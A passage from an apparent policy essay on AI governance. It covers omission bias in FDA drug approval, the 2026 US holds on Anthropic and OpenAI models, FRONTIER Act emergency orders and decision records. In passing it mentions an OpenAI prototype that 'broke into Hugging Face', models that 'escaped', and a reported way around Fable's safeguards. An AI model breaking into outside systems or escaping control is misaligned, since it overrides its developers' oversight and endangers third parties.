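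### Two mistakes a medicines regulator can make

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can err by approving a harmful drug or by keeping a good one off the market. If an approved drug damages people's hearts, the patients know what they took, their doctors can report it, and an investigator can find out who signed the approval. If a drug that prevents heart attacks arrives two years late, nobody can identify the people it would have saved, and their families blame the disease. Nobody can identify the victims of a pause in AI development either.

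Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could find no case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, but that hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count.

The agency's best-known official is Frances Kelsey, who held up the sedative thalidomide in 1960 and 1961 because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. In 1982, Henry Miller's FDA team reviewed the first human insulin made by genetic engineering. By his account, they were ready to approve it after about four months, when reviews usually took more than two years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was good but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller got the signature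 from the supervisor's boss.

### Omission bias

Harmful action draws more blame than harmful delay partly because it has visible victims and a clear cause. But people also judge harm from action more harshly than harm from inaction when the victims and the outcome are the same, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children, and participants stated the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Anyone who cared only about a child's survival would accept any rate below 10 per 10,000. Most people set their limit well below that, and the reluctant ones accepted about 5 on average. Participants gave similar answers when they imagined setting policy for many children. Some explained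 that they would be responsible for a death from the vaccine but less so for a death from flu.

In another version, the vaccine killed only children in a vulnerable group that no available test could identify. The overall risk was unchanged, but people became even less willing to vaccinate.

In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked participants to judge John, a tennis player who dines with a stronger opponent the night before their match. John knows that an ingredient in the salad dressing will make his rival ill. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another the rival orders it himself and John keeps quiet. John wants his rival to fall ill in both endings, and the rival does, yet many participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing. These participants tended to think that his silence had not caused the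 illness.

Later experiments in the same paper found that an omission seemed more innocent when the harm had another obvious cause, and when the harm would have happened even if the person had been absent or ignorant.

The finding has held up fairly well. Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the tennis experiment with a larger group in 2020 and got a similar result. The vaccine studies are more contested, because Connolly and Reb argued in 2003 that the way the questions were asked had exaggerated people's reluctance to vaccinate.

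Some philosophers would deny that this is a bias, because they think doing harm is worse than allowing it. That is a reasonable view of a stranger who walks past an accident, but it is a weaker defence for a regulator, because deciding on applications is her job and a patient who dies waiting for a drug has lost as much as one who dies from taking it.

### How cautious the FDA should be

A useless drug can beat a placebo in a trial by luck. The FDA's usual standard allows this to happen about 2.5% of the time. A looser standard would let more useless drugs through, along with their side effects, but would reject fewer good ones.

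Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, used US data on the burden of disease to estimate what patients lose from each kind of mistake, then calculated which standard would do the least total harm for a number of deadly diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times looser than the usual one. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than usual.

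On these figures, the FDA is far too cautious about some diseases and slightly too lenient about others, because it applies much the same standard to patients who can safely wait and patients who cannot. The figures depend on estimates, such as how bad a typical side effect is.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA is cautious because its power rests on its reputation with doctors, drug companies, Congress and the public. Withdrawing an approved drug makes a mistake public, whereas the agency can approve a delayed drug later without embarrassment. An official who wants to protect the agency therefore has a reason to ask for another study.

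The same concern for reputation can also speed up approvals. In a 2002 study of 450 drugs, Carpenter found that the FDA moved faster when a wealthy patient organisation represented the disease or when the press covered it heavily. AIDS patients had pressed for faster access to treatments in October 1988, when protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters. Later that month the agency issued rules to speed up drugs for life-threatening illnesses. People who are dying of a known disease can organise and give interviews, which makes the victims of delay as visible as the victims of a bad drug.

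### Letting a model through

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so patients wait if the agency does nothing. But a developer may release a new AI model unless somebody stops it, so an official who oversees AI allows the release by doing nothing.

Suppose the commerce secretary receives a warning about a model. If she suspends it, she has visibly acted, a named company loses money, and its customers know who cut them off. If she does nothing and the model causes a disaster, people will blame the developer first, and the release would have gone ahead even if she had never heard of the model. These features made omissions look innocent in the experiments, so omission bias favours release in this case.

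The reaction to the June order on Anthropic's models fits this. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). He may well have been right, but a decision to leave the models alone would have drawn no such criticism.

Doing nothing would not protect the secretary completely. She would still have to fear that a warning she ignored would become public. After a catastrophe, the warning would look much clearer than it did when it arrived, because people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened.

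It would also be hard to calculate the right level of caution for AI as Isakov and his colleagues did for drugs. Just Security points out that scientists can test a drug as a fixed compound, while a model's behaviour changes with further training, what users type and the systems it connects to. Researchers also dispute many of the tests for dangerous abilities, and there are no statistics on AI catastrophes comparable to those on disease.

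Company leaders face the opposite pressure to the FDA's. Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, Google executives told staff that the company was moving more cautiously than a start-up because mistakes would harm it more. About two months later, Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard. In the worked example of the $800 billion firm, an executive who waits gives up $20 billion that shareholders can see in return for a lower risk of a disaster that probably would not have happened anyway.

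When the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, Altman began his announcement with "Bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He added that OpenAI was working to reach general availability as fast as it could.

Investors may also come to fear that a government will order AI models switched off. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that this risk was a concern for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. That gives the company a reason to keep officials happy, which may or may not make its models safer.

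### The releases the government held back in 2026

A government that stops a model should have to explain itself as much as a company that releases one. In 2026 the US government stopped models and explained very little.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review in which developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the actual delay can exceed 30 days because companies usually give trusted partners access before the public. The order ruled out mandatory licensing.

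Ten days later, the US government issued its export control order on Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws. Two days later, a senior official whom Fox Business did not name blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

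OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June but, at the administration's request, limited it to about 20 customers. O'Brien reports that the administration had approved each of them. OpenAI described them more softly, as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The same day, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a select group, which Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The administration cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on about 8 July.

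In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) went further, writing in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". "Regularly" looks too strong, because the documented cases are the Anthropic models, which the government stopped after their release, and GPT-5.6, which it delayed by about twelve days. According to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied approving releases at all. That is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.6 delay, whatever the process is called.

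The review criteria can fairly be called "unspecified". The government finished its review framework in August but planned to share the details only with participating companies, as Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Its tests of hacking ability are classified. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Officials had also told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

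In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep models from British government testers until it was sure US systems were secure (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The request could remove an outside check, though it did not block a release. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch.

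Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials were wrong to stop Fable or to clear GPT-5.6. The secrecy also makes favouritism easy. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the administration, warns that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Representative Trahan objected to how officials decided: "No law. No process. No oversight."

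### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July 2026 text of Trahan's own bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets out how the commerce secretary would issue the emergency orders that executives could go to prison for defying (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August one House member was still pressing for a September committee session to amend the bill and vote on it.

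The secretary would normally start with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. She could skip the notice if the danger was too imminent, but she would have to explain why in writing. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide it. She has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

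A final order lasts 90 days and needs a written statement of the facts and the main reasons. She can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new written finding on the facts as they then stand. Keeping one model suspended for two years would therefore take a provisional order, a final order and seven renewals.

Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. The public would see redacted versions of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but would not see provisional orders. A model could therefore be off the market for 45 days before the secretary had to publish anything.

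The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent a repeat of the June order if officials cited the same kind of danger, but they might still get around the rule by citing a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a rival country.

The bill has far fewer rules for a secretary who does nothing. Private verification organisations would assess the largest developers and would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the secretary within 72 hours. She "may" then issue an order, but the bill does not require her to answer the verifier or record her reasons if she decides against it.

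| What the secretary does | Explanation the bill requires | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Issues a provisional order | Preliminary basis | The developer, and Congress within 3 days |
| Issues or renews a final order | Facts and main reasons | The developer, Congress within 3 days, and the public |
| Lifts an order | Written basis | The developer, Congress within 7 days, and the public |
| Refuses to lift an order | Written basis | The developer |
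| Lets an order lapse | Basis for the lapse | Congress within 7 days |
| Receives a warning and issues no order | None | Nobody |

Some information would still get out. State attorneys general who signed up would receive the verifier's referral, and the verifier's regular reports would appear in redacted form. But her twice-yearly report to Congress covers the orders she made and need not mention any she decided against.

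General law does not fill the gap. Federal agencies must briefly explain why they denied a formal written request, but a verifier's referral may not count as one. Courts also generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Supreme Court held this in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), after the FDA declined a request from death row prisoners to act against the drugs that states used for lethal injection.

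### Three remedies

Congress could require officials to give reasons for waiting as well as for acting. Under current US transport law, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing to a safety recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board and must give detailed reasons for refusing it. The public can read the recommendation and the reply. A similar rule in the FRONTIER Act could give the commerce secretary three days to issue an order or explain why not. If she chose to wait, her decision and reasons would be on record.

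The explanation might have to stay secret for a while, because publishing the details of an unfixed danger could help somebody exploit it. Congress could see it at once and the public later. Verifiers might also refer every doubtful case to protect themselves, and the secretary's staff might answer with stock phrases. The bill's high threshold, an imminent catastrophic risk, should keep referrals few.

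The FDA's experience suggests that a regulator's silence also leaves the company to explain the decision to the public. For many years the agency published its reasons for approving drugs but kept its rejection letters confidential. In a 2015 study, Lurie and colleagues compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. In 11 cases the company had announced nothing, and in 13 its press release gave none of the FDA's reasons. The FDA began publishing batches of the letters in 2025.

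A second remedy is to publish an estimate of what the delay costs. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would weigh benefits against risk, but the secretary would have to make a finding only about the risk. Suppose a six-month hold would cost the public $30 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The hold would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.3 percentage points. Publishing these estimates would give critics specific figures to dispute.

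The estimate would be easy to manipulate. Developers know most about the benefits of their models and would exaggerate them, while a secretary who had already decided could choose a figure to support her decision. The effects of a suspension also depend on what other models are available. If Stamos and Anthropic were right that other models could do what worried the government, suspending Fable prevented little harm, but it also did less harm, because some customers could switch. Even a rough range would be better than leaving out the harm from delay, since people who never learn of a delayed benefit cannot complain about losing it.

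The FRONTIER Act already contains the remedy of automatic expiry. An official must act to continue a pause, so it cannot drag on merely because nobody wants to admit that it was a mistake. The pause that Sanders and Casar proposed works the other way, because a new agency that wrote its rules slowly would prolong it without deciding to.

But when an order expires, a model can be released without anyone deciding that it should be, and the FRONTIER Act would make a missed deadline hard to fix. The secretary could issue a final order only while a provisional one was in force, and could not issue a second provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts were materially different. If she failed to renew an order in time, for instance during a government shutdown, the developer could resume and she might have no way to stop it. That is a serious fault if the order was preventing the publication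 of weights. Congress could let orders lapse automatically when they cover models that run only on a company's servers, but require a signed decision to end an order against publishing weights.

Deadlines can also lead to hurried decisions. Congress has set target dates for FDA reviews since 1992. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data. A 30-day review of a new model might have the same problem.

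### Whether a mistaken pause can be undone

One objection to treating blame for action and blame for delay alike is that a government can end a mistaken pause but may be unable to repair a mistaken release. On this view, officials should need much better reasons to release a dangerous model than to hold one back.

One objection to calling a pause reversible is that the deaths of patients waiting for a delayed treatment are as permanent as deaths caused by an escaped model. Calling the pause reversible makes these deaths easy to overlook, like those caused by slow drug approval.

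Both sides are partly right, as a numerical example shows. Suppose that holding back a model causes 1,000 deaths a month by delaying treatments, and that releasing it now carries a 1% chance of killing a million people. Six months of testing would halve that risk. The testing would save 5,000 lives on average, but the delay would cause 6,000 deaths, so on these numbers the government should allow the release, even though a pause can be reversed and a release can't.

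Now suppose there is an even chance that the model will pass its tests after two months, with the same overall gain in safety. The average delay falls to four months and causes 4,000 deaths, so the pause becomes the better choice. Being able to end a pause early reduces the deaths it causes, but only if somebody looks at the evidence after two months and is willing to act on it.

The size of the possible catastrophe matters even more. If it would kill ten million people, the same testing saves 50,000 lives on average, and the full six months are easily worth it. Deaths from a pause accumulate at a roughly steady rate, which people can estimate and can stop by ending the pause, while the worst outcome of a release has no such limit. This is a good reason for more caution in releasing weights or giving a model wide access inside a company, but officials should still estimate the harm that caution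 causes.

Limited release can reduce the conflict. During the partial restrictions of June, some network defenders could use Mythos 5, and the government could still have withdrawn it. Everyone not on the list of permitted users had to wait, including any small hospital that could have used the model to find holes in its own systems. If criminals broke into such a hospital during those weeks, its patients probably blamed the criminals rather than the delay.

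## Written records of decisions to release, hold back or pause a model

A decision record is a document, written at the time of a decision, that lists the choice, who made it, what evidence they had and which objections they overruled. People who later judge a release or a delay already know how it turned out, and the record lets them see how the choice looked beforehand.

### What goes into a record

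A good record lists the options considered, including those rejected. It summarises the evidence and states probabilities as numbers, because "unlikely" can mean 1% to one reader and 20% to another. It names the person who made the final choice, so that nobody has to work this out later when many committees were involved. People who disagreed explain why in their own words, and the decider writes down what would change their mind.

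The table shows two invented records, one from a company with a finished model and one from a minister considering a pause in the development of frontier models.

| | Release | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Publish the weights; offer the model on company servers; test for six months first | Pause; carry on |
| Main evidence | Safety tests and an outside team's report | Recent escapes; intelligence about a rival country |
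| Probabilities | Catastrophe: 1% if published, 0.4% on servers, 0.2% on servers after testing | Rival carries on regardless: 30% |
| Decision | Offer on servers now | Pause |
| Dissent | Head of testing: testing would cut the risk by 0.4 points, not 0.2 | Economic adviser: rival carries on, 70% |
| Decider | Chief executive | Minister |
| What would change it | Outsiders defeat the safeguards within a month | Proof that the rival is training a larger model |

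Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and that waiting six months would cost the public $30 billion, as in the earlier example. The company thinks testing would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $20 billion, so it doesn't wait. It also decides against publishing the weights, because that would add 0.6 points of risk, or $60 billion in expected harm, for benefits it puts at $15 billion. The head of testing thinks the tests would lower the risk by 0.4 points, which is worth $40 billion, so on her figures the company should wait. Anyone who reads the record can see that they disagree only about how much testing would lower the risk.

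The pause costs $120 billion over two years at the same rate. The minister believes it would avoid $200 billion of expected harm if the rival stopped too, but only $50 billion if the rival carried on. If there is a 30% chance that the rival carries on, the pause avoids $155 billion of harm on average and is worthwhile. If the chance is 70%, as the adviser estimates, the average falls to $95 billion, which is less than the pause costs. The pause breaks even when the chance that the rival carries on is about 53%.

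If the minister learns after six months that the rival has carried on, the remaining 18 months would cost $90 billion and avoid at most $50 billion, so she should end the pause. She can do this without admitting that the original decision was foolish, because she wrote down in advance what would end it. She therefore has less reason to prolong the pause in the hope that an alarming discovery will justify it, as a leader might prolong a losing war in the hope of a victory.

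### Evidence for a court, and protection from hindsight

A written record makes punishment easier. If a prosecutor has to prove that an executive knew about a danger, the executive's signature beneath the testers' objections is most of the proof.

It can also protect her. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Documentation Paradox*, by a lawyer at the bank Société Générale, describes how much company law already depends on paperwork. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors can be liable for failing to oversee a company. The courts check minutes, committee charters and reports to see whether the board had set up a system for monitoring risks.

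Careful decision-makers need the protection of a written record because people judge badly in hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a chance of about 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. People asked to answer as if they had never learned the outcome still rated it too likely.

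Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found a similar effect in a legal setting in 1995. In one group, 24% thought a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. A second group considered the same evidence but was told that a flood had happened, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Warning people about hindsight bias made little difference.

A thick file of test results may not protect a careful executive from hindsight bias, because people who know how a decision turned out can judge the same evidence more harshly. A record that explains how the decision could have turned out well or badly should help more. Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1977 that the bias shrinks when people have to explain how the opposite result could have come about.

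A catastrophe is some evidence that the recorded estimate of its risk was too low. Suppose an executive wrote down a 1% risk and the catastrophe happened. It would have been ten times as likely if the true risk was 10%. A reviewer who had thought there was a one in twenty chance that the risk was 10%, and otherwise accepted the 1% estimate, should now put that chance at about one in three. That justifies a close look at how the executive reached her estimate, but it doesn't show that she was careless.

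### When expecting to explain a decision improves it

Having to write the record might also lead to a better decision, although a 1999 research review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability often fails to improve judgment and sometimes makes people's biases worse. People think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how people decide than in any particular result.

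People tend to say what they know their audience wants to hear, as a chief executive may when writing to a board that badly wants a launch. People who learn only after committing to a view that they must explain it spend their effort defending it, as may happen when staff write up the reasons for a launch a week later. A company therefore has to write the record before it makes the decision, and it should know that somebody outside the company will read it.

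Several experiments have compared people who must justify their methods with people who must answer for results. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) had people invest in one of a company's products and then told them it had done badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they decided then put less money into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on results. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) found that accountability for method made people's probability estimates match reality better, while accountability for results mostly made the estimates more erratic.

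A larger and longer study supports the opposite conclusion. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy made more accurate forecasts than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The reasoning group was better at sharing knowledge that helped others. Holding forecasters accountable for both kept much of each advantage.

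The tournament is probably the better guide for people who get regular feedback. Its forecasters could see how their questions resolved and learn from their mistakes, whereas nobody can learn much about a 1% risk of catastrophe by watching whether it happens. A forum can sensibly judge only the method behind such an estimate. But a record can also include predictions about smaller events that can be checked, such as a 10% chance that outsiders will defeat a safeguard within a month. If a company gave 30 such events a 10% chance each and its estimates were right, about three should happen. If the events were also independent, nine or more would happen only about once in 500 times. A regulator who saw nine would have good reason to distrust the company's other numbers, well before any disaster.

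### What the laws require

No law on frontier models requires a developer to record internal dissent over a release. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a record of the reasons for a release.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they review risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of those assessments and their results. They need not explain why the results justified the release, even though they must publish a justification within 30 days if they make a material change to the framework.

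The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have required large developers to keep details of their tests for as long as a model was deployed, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments made the Act nearly the same as California's SB 53, as Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows clause by clause.

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds a yearly outside audit. The version that the state senate passed requires the auditor to describe and explain any material departure from the law's requirements. If a company followed every requirement but released a model over its testers' objections, the auditor would have no departure to explain.

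California also requires large developers to give safety staff a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company, which may leave a written record of dissent. The Illinois law also imposes whistleblower duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Gluck notes that New York's Act has no such protection. These reports exist only if an employee is worried enough to make one, and nobody has to attach them to the decisions they concern.

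The EU Code asks for much more. Companies choose whether to follow it, and they may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with a section called "Reasons for proceeding". According to the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes on its AI Act website, this section must contain:

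- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- a description of how the company made the decision, including whether outside evaluators influenced it.

The company can get an extension of up to 15 business days for the full report, but it must send its reasons without delay. It must update the report if one of the listed conditions occurs or if the model is involved in a serious incident or near miss.

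These rules cover much of what a decision record needs but leave large gaps. The company does not have to list the options it rejected or report what its own staff thought. It does have to include available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, so the AI Office may see their objections. The Code assigns responsibility for risks to particular levels of management but does not require the company to name who made the final choice. The report is also due only when a company puts a model on the market, so OpenAI would not have needed one for its prototype, which was still unreleased when it broke into Hugging Face.

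Signatories must keep their technical documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but they may wait until the AI Office asks before assembling that information. A company could therefore write its account of a decision after the damage is done, when hindsight and the urge to defend itself are strongest.

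The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that has not become law, would mostly preserve the work of outsiders. Large developers would have to keep each yearly audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years. The largest would have to keep their licensed verification organisations' reports and the supporting material for at least five years. They would also have to answer a verifier's recommendations in writing within 14 days, and the verifier would then give a signed opinion on whether the answer was adequate. This would record disagreements between the company and its verifier, but not those between the chief executive and staff. Verifiers could ask for any records they reasonably needed, but the company would not have to create a record of its deliberations.

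The bill requires more of a government that stops a model. The commerce secretary's order would have to describe the conduct that creates the danger, the criteria for lifting the order and any corrective action that would remove the risk. These details and the written reasons required for a final order would make up most of a decision record, except for any dissent and the drawbacks of the delay.

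| Rules | Reasons for a release | Internal dissent | How long developers keep records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not required | Not required | Redacted material: 5 years |
| RAISE Act | Not required | Not required | Redacted material: 5 years |
| SB 315 | Not required | Not required | Audit report: deployment plus 5 years |
| EU Code | Required | Not required | Technical documentation: 10 years |
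| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not required | Not required | Audit report: deployment plus 5 years; verifier's report and supporting material: 5 years |

Five years is a short time to keep records of an irreversible decision. If a verifier finished its report in January 2027 and the developer then published the weights, the developer could destroy the report in January 2032 while other people were still using copies of the model. Tying the retention period to deployment may not help, because a developer could argue that deployment ended when it took the weights off its website. Developers should keep records of a decision to publish weights for as long as anyone might misuse the model, which in practice means indefinitely, and storing a few thousand pages costs almost nothing.

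Some companies have promised more than US law requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with the safety policies of leading developers. One of them, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, commits the company to documenting its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. But the group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

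### Documentation throughout development

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers write down a model's intended capabilities before training, then document every new capability and safety measure as they go. If an unexpected capability appeared, developers would pause and assess it. For each major release, they would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for its planned use.

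They also want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to make its voluntary AI guidelines cover trade-offs between risks and the reasons for each choice. They base this partly on research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that officials strategically overlooked uncomfortable knowledge while following the formal procedures.

Kierans and colleagues argue that companies might do this without a new law, because US courts can already find a company negligent for not taking a reasonable precaution, even if nobody in its industry takes it. In 1932, a court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for lost cargo because the boats had no working radio to receive storm warnings, though few tugs carried one. NIST's guidelines suggest having a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk, and Kierans and colleagues conclude that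 a company without such a plan may already be breaching its duty of care. This is plausible but untested, and a court could treat the guidelines as one piece of evidence among many.

It is a good idea to start the written record early, because executives have usually committed to releasing something by the time they choose a release date. The safety case is less suitable as a record of the decision, because its author is arguing that the system is safe and has no reason to include the best argument that it isn't. Attaching a short dissent from the head of testing would help.

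Kierans and colleagues would reward certified companies by capping their liability, as US law does for nuclear operators. Weil's objection to such caps applies to this proposal.

### Lawsuits, secrets and boilerplate

Lawyers commonly object that people stop writing things down if their words may end up in court, and there is good evidence for this. In a 2024 antitrust ruling, Judge Amit Mehta said he was taken aback by how far Google went to avoid creating a paper trail. The company had trained staff to avoid certain words, and employees copied lawyers into emails to make them look like confidential legal advice. Mehta did not impose sanctions.

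Probabilities are especially risky to include in a decision record. In an experiment that the economist Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish a carmaker more if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. A developer that wrote "0.4% chance of catastrophe" and released the model anyway might look worse to a jury than one that never made an estimate.

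Companies may find it harder to avoid leaving records as AI tools spread. *The Documentation Paradox* notes that a meeting with an AI notetaker produces a recording, a transcript, a summary and several drafts instead of one set of minutes. Lawyers can demand all of these in a lawsuit, and courts disagree about when using an AI tool forfeits legal confidentiality. The article recommends deciding in advance which version is the official record and letting the others expire unless the law requires the company to keep them. That is sensible for ordinary meetings but would be a bad rule for a meeting about publishing a model's weights, because the discarded transcript may contain the only record of an objection.

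Honest records also contain secrets, such as weaknesses in a model that criminals could exploit and details of its training that would help competitors. The US laws allow developers to black out such material in the documents they publish.

The remaining objection is that records turn into boilerplate. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that preparing it had become a box-ticking exercise because everyone assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe anyway. An AI company whose last ten releases went well could easily start treating its records the same way, especially if a language model drafted them.

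### Sealed deposits, safe harbours and missing records

A company could protect its secrets by depositing each record, sealed, with an independent body on the day of the decision. The record would stay sealed until a set date, a serious incident or a court order, though an outside reviewer might read it earlier. In a cheaper version, the company keeps the text and gives the regulator a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. The company could not swap in a more flattering version, because the code would no longer match. But it could still lose the text, so depositing the full record is safer.

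A sealed deposit doesn't remove the fear of lawsuits, because a court could order the independent body to open it. Legislators would have to limit how lawyers could use the contents. US law already bars anyone from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on air accidents as evidence in a suit for damages. A similar rule for AI could stop a company from using a written objection against the employee who wrote it, and stop plaintiffs from treating the existence of a risk estimate as proof of recklessness. The rule should not put the whole record off limits, because a forum would need it to punish an executive who lied about a test.

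Safe harbours reward companies that can produce records. Since January 2026, Texas has let companies defend themselves by documenting that they followed NIST's guidelines. This protection has to be limited, because a company that could escape all liability by keeping complete records would lose its incentive to take care, as it would have under the shield proposed in Illinois's SB 3444. A better safe harbour would protect the company from punitive damages and careful executives from personal penalties, but still let victims claim compensation. It would apply only if the company had written the record before the decision and included any dissent.

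The penalty for a missing record has to be at least as severe as the consequences of the worst thing the record might show. Suppose a record would show that a chief executive overruled her testers, adding $2 billion to a court's award. If the penalty for losing it were $1 million a day for a year, the company would save about $1.6 billion by losing it. Halliburton's $200,000 fine for destroying evidence was a much smaller deterrent. A court can remove this incentive by assuming that a missing record was as damaging as the other side alleges. In the games company Epic's lawsuit against Google, the judge told jurors they could assume that deleted chats would have hurt Google's case, and in 2023 they found for Epic.

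The FRONTIER Act handles record-keeping badly. Its $1 million daily penalty would apply to a developer that lost a yearly audit report, but the penalty clause for verifiers' reports, which are more thorough, lists seven subsections and omits the one on keeping records. The omission may be a drafting mistake, because the clause does list a subsection that only lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports.

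A penalty for losing documents does not deter people from leaving them unwritten. *The Documentation Paradox* reports that US regulators have imposed more than $2 billion in penalties since 2021 on financial firms over business messages sent through unofficial channels, so regulators can sometimes find conversations that people tried to keep off the official record. It is easier to notice that a required statement is missing. A release form could have a line for each of a few named people, such as the heads of testing and security, on which they must write whether they agree and why. Leaving a line blank would then be a violation. An executive could still appoint people who always agree, although ten releases without a recorded objection would make a regulator suspicious.

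A regulator could check the written record of a release decision on the day of the release. For published weights it would have to check earlier, and Congress could forbid developers to publish weights until they had deposited a complete record. The regulator would only need to check that someone had signed the decision and that objectors had been able to state their objections, not judge whether the decision was right.

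## Independent reviews on a fixed schedule

A decision record does little good until somebody outside the organisation reads it. The Rogers Commission read Boisjoly's memo about the O-rings only after seven astronauts had died. A scheduled review is an outside examination held on a fixed date whether or not anything has gone wrong, so reviewers can read the records before the next decision.

### What a fixed date adds

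Most inquiries start because somebody calls for one, which amounts to an accusation. The people best placed to make it often share responsibility for whatever the inquiry might find. If the law set the review date before a two-year pause began, the review would go ahead without requiring the minister who ordered the pause to admit any doubt.

In the earlier example, ending the pause after six months would save at least $40 billion if the rival country had carried on despite it. The minister put the chance of that at 30%, so a guaranteed review at six months is worth at least $12 billion on average, provided she acts on it.

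In Britain, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation reports on the main terrorism law every year, even if there has been no attack. The reviewer can read secret material, and ministers must put the report before Parliament.

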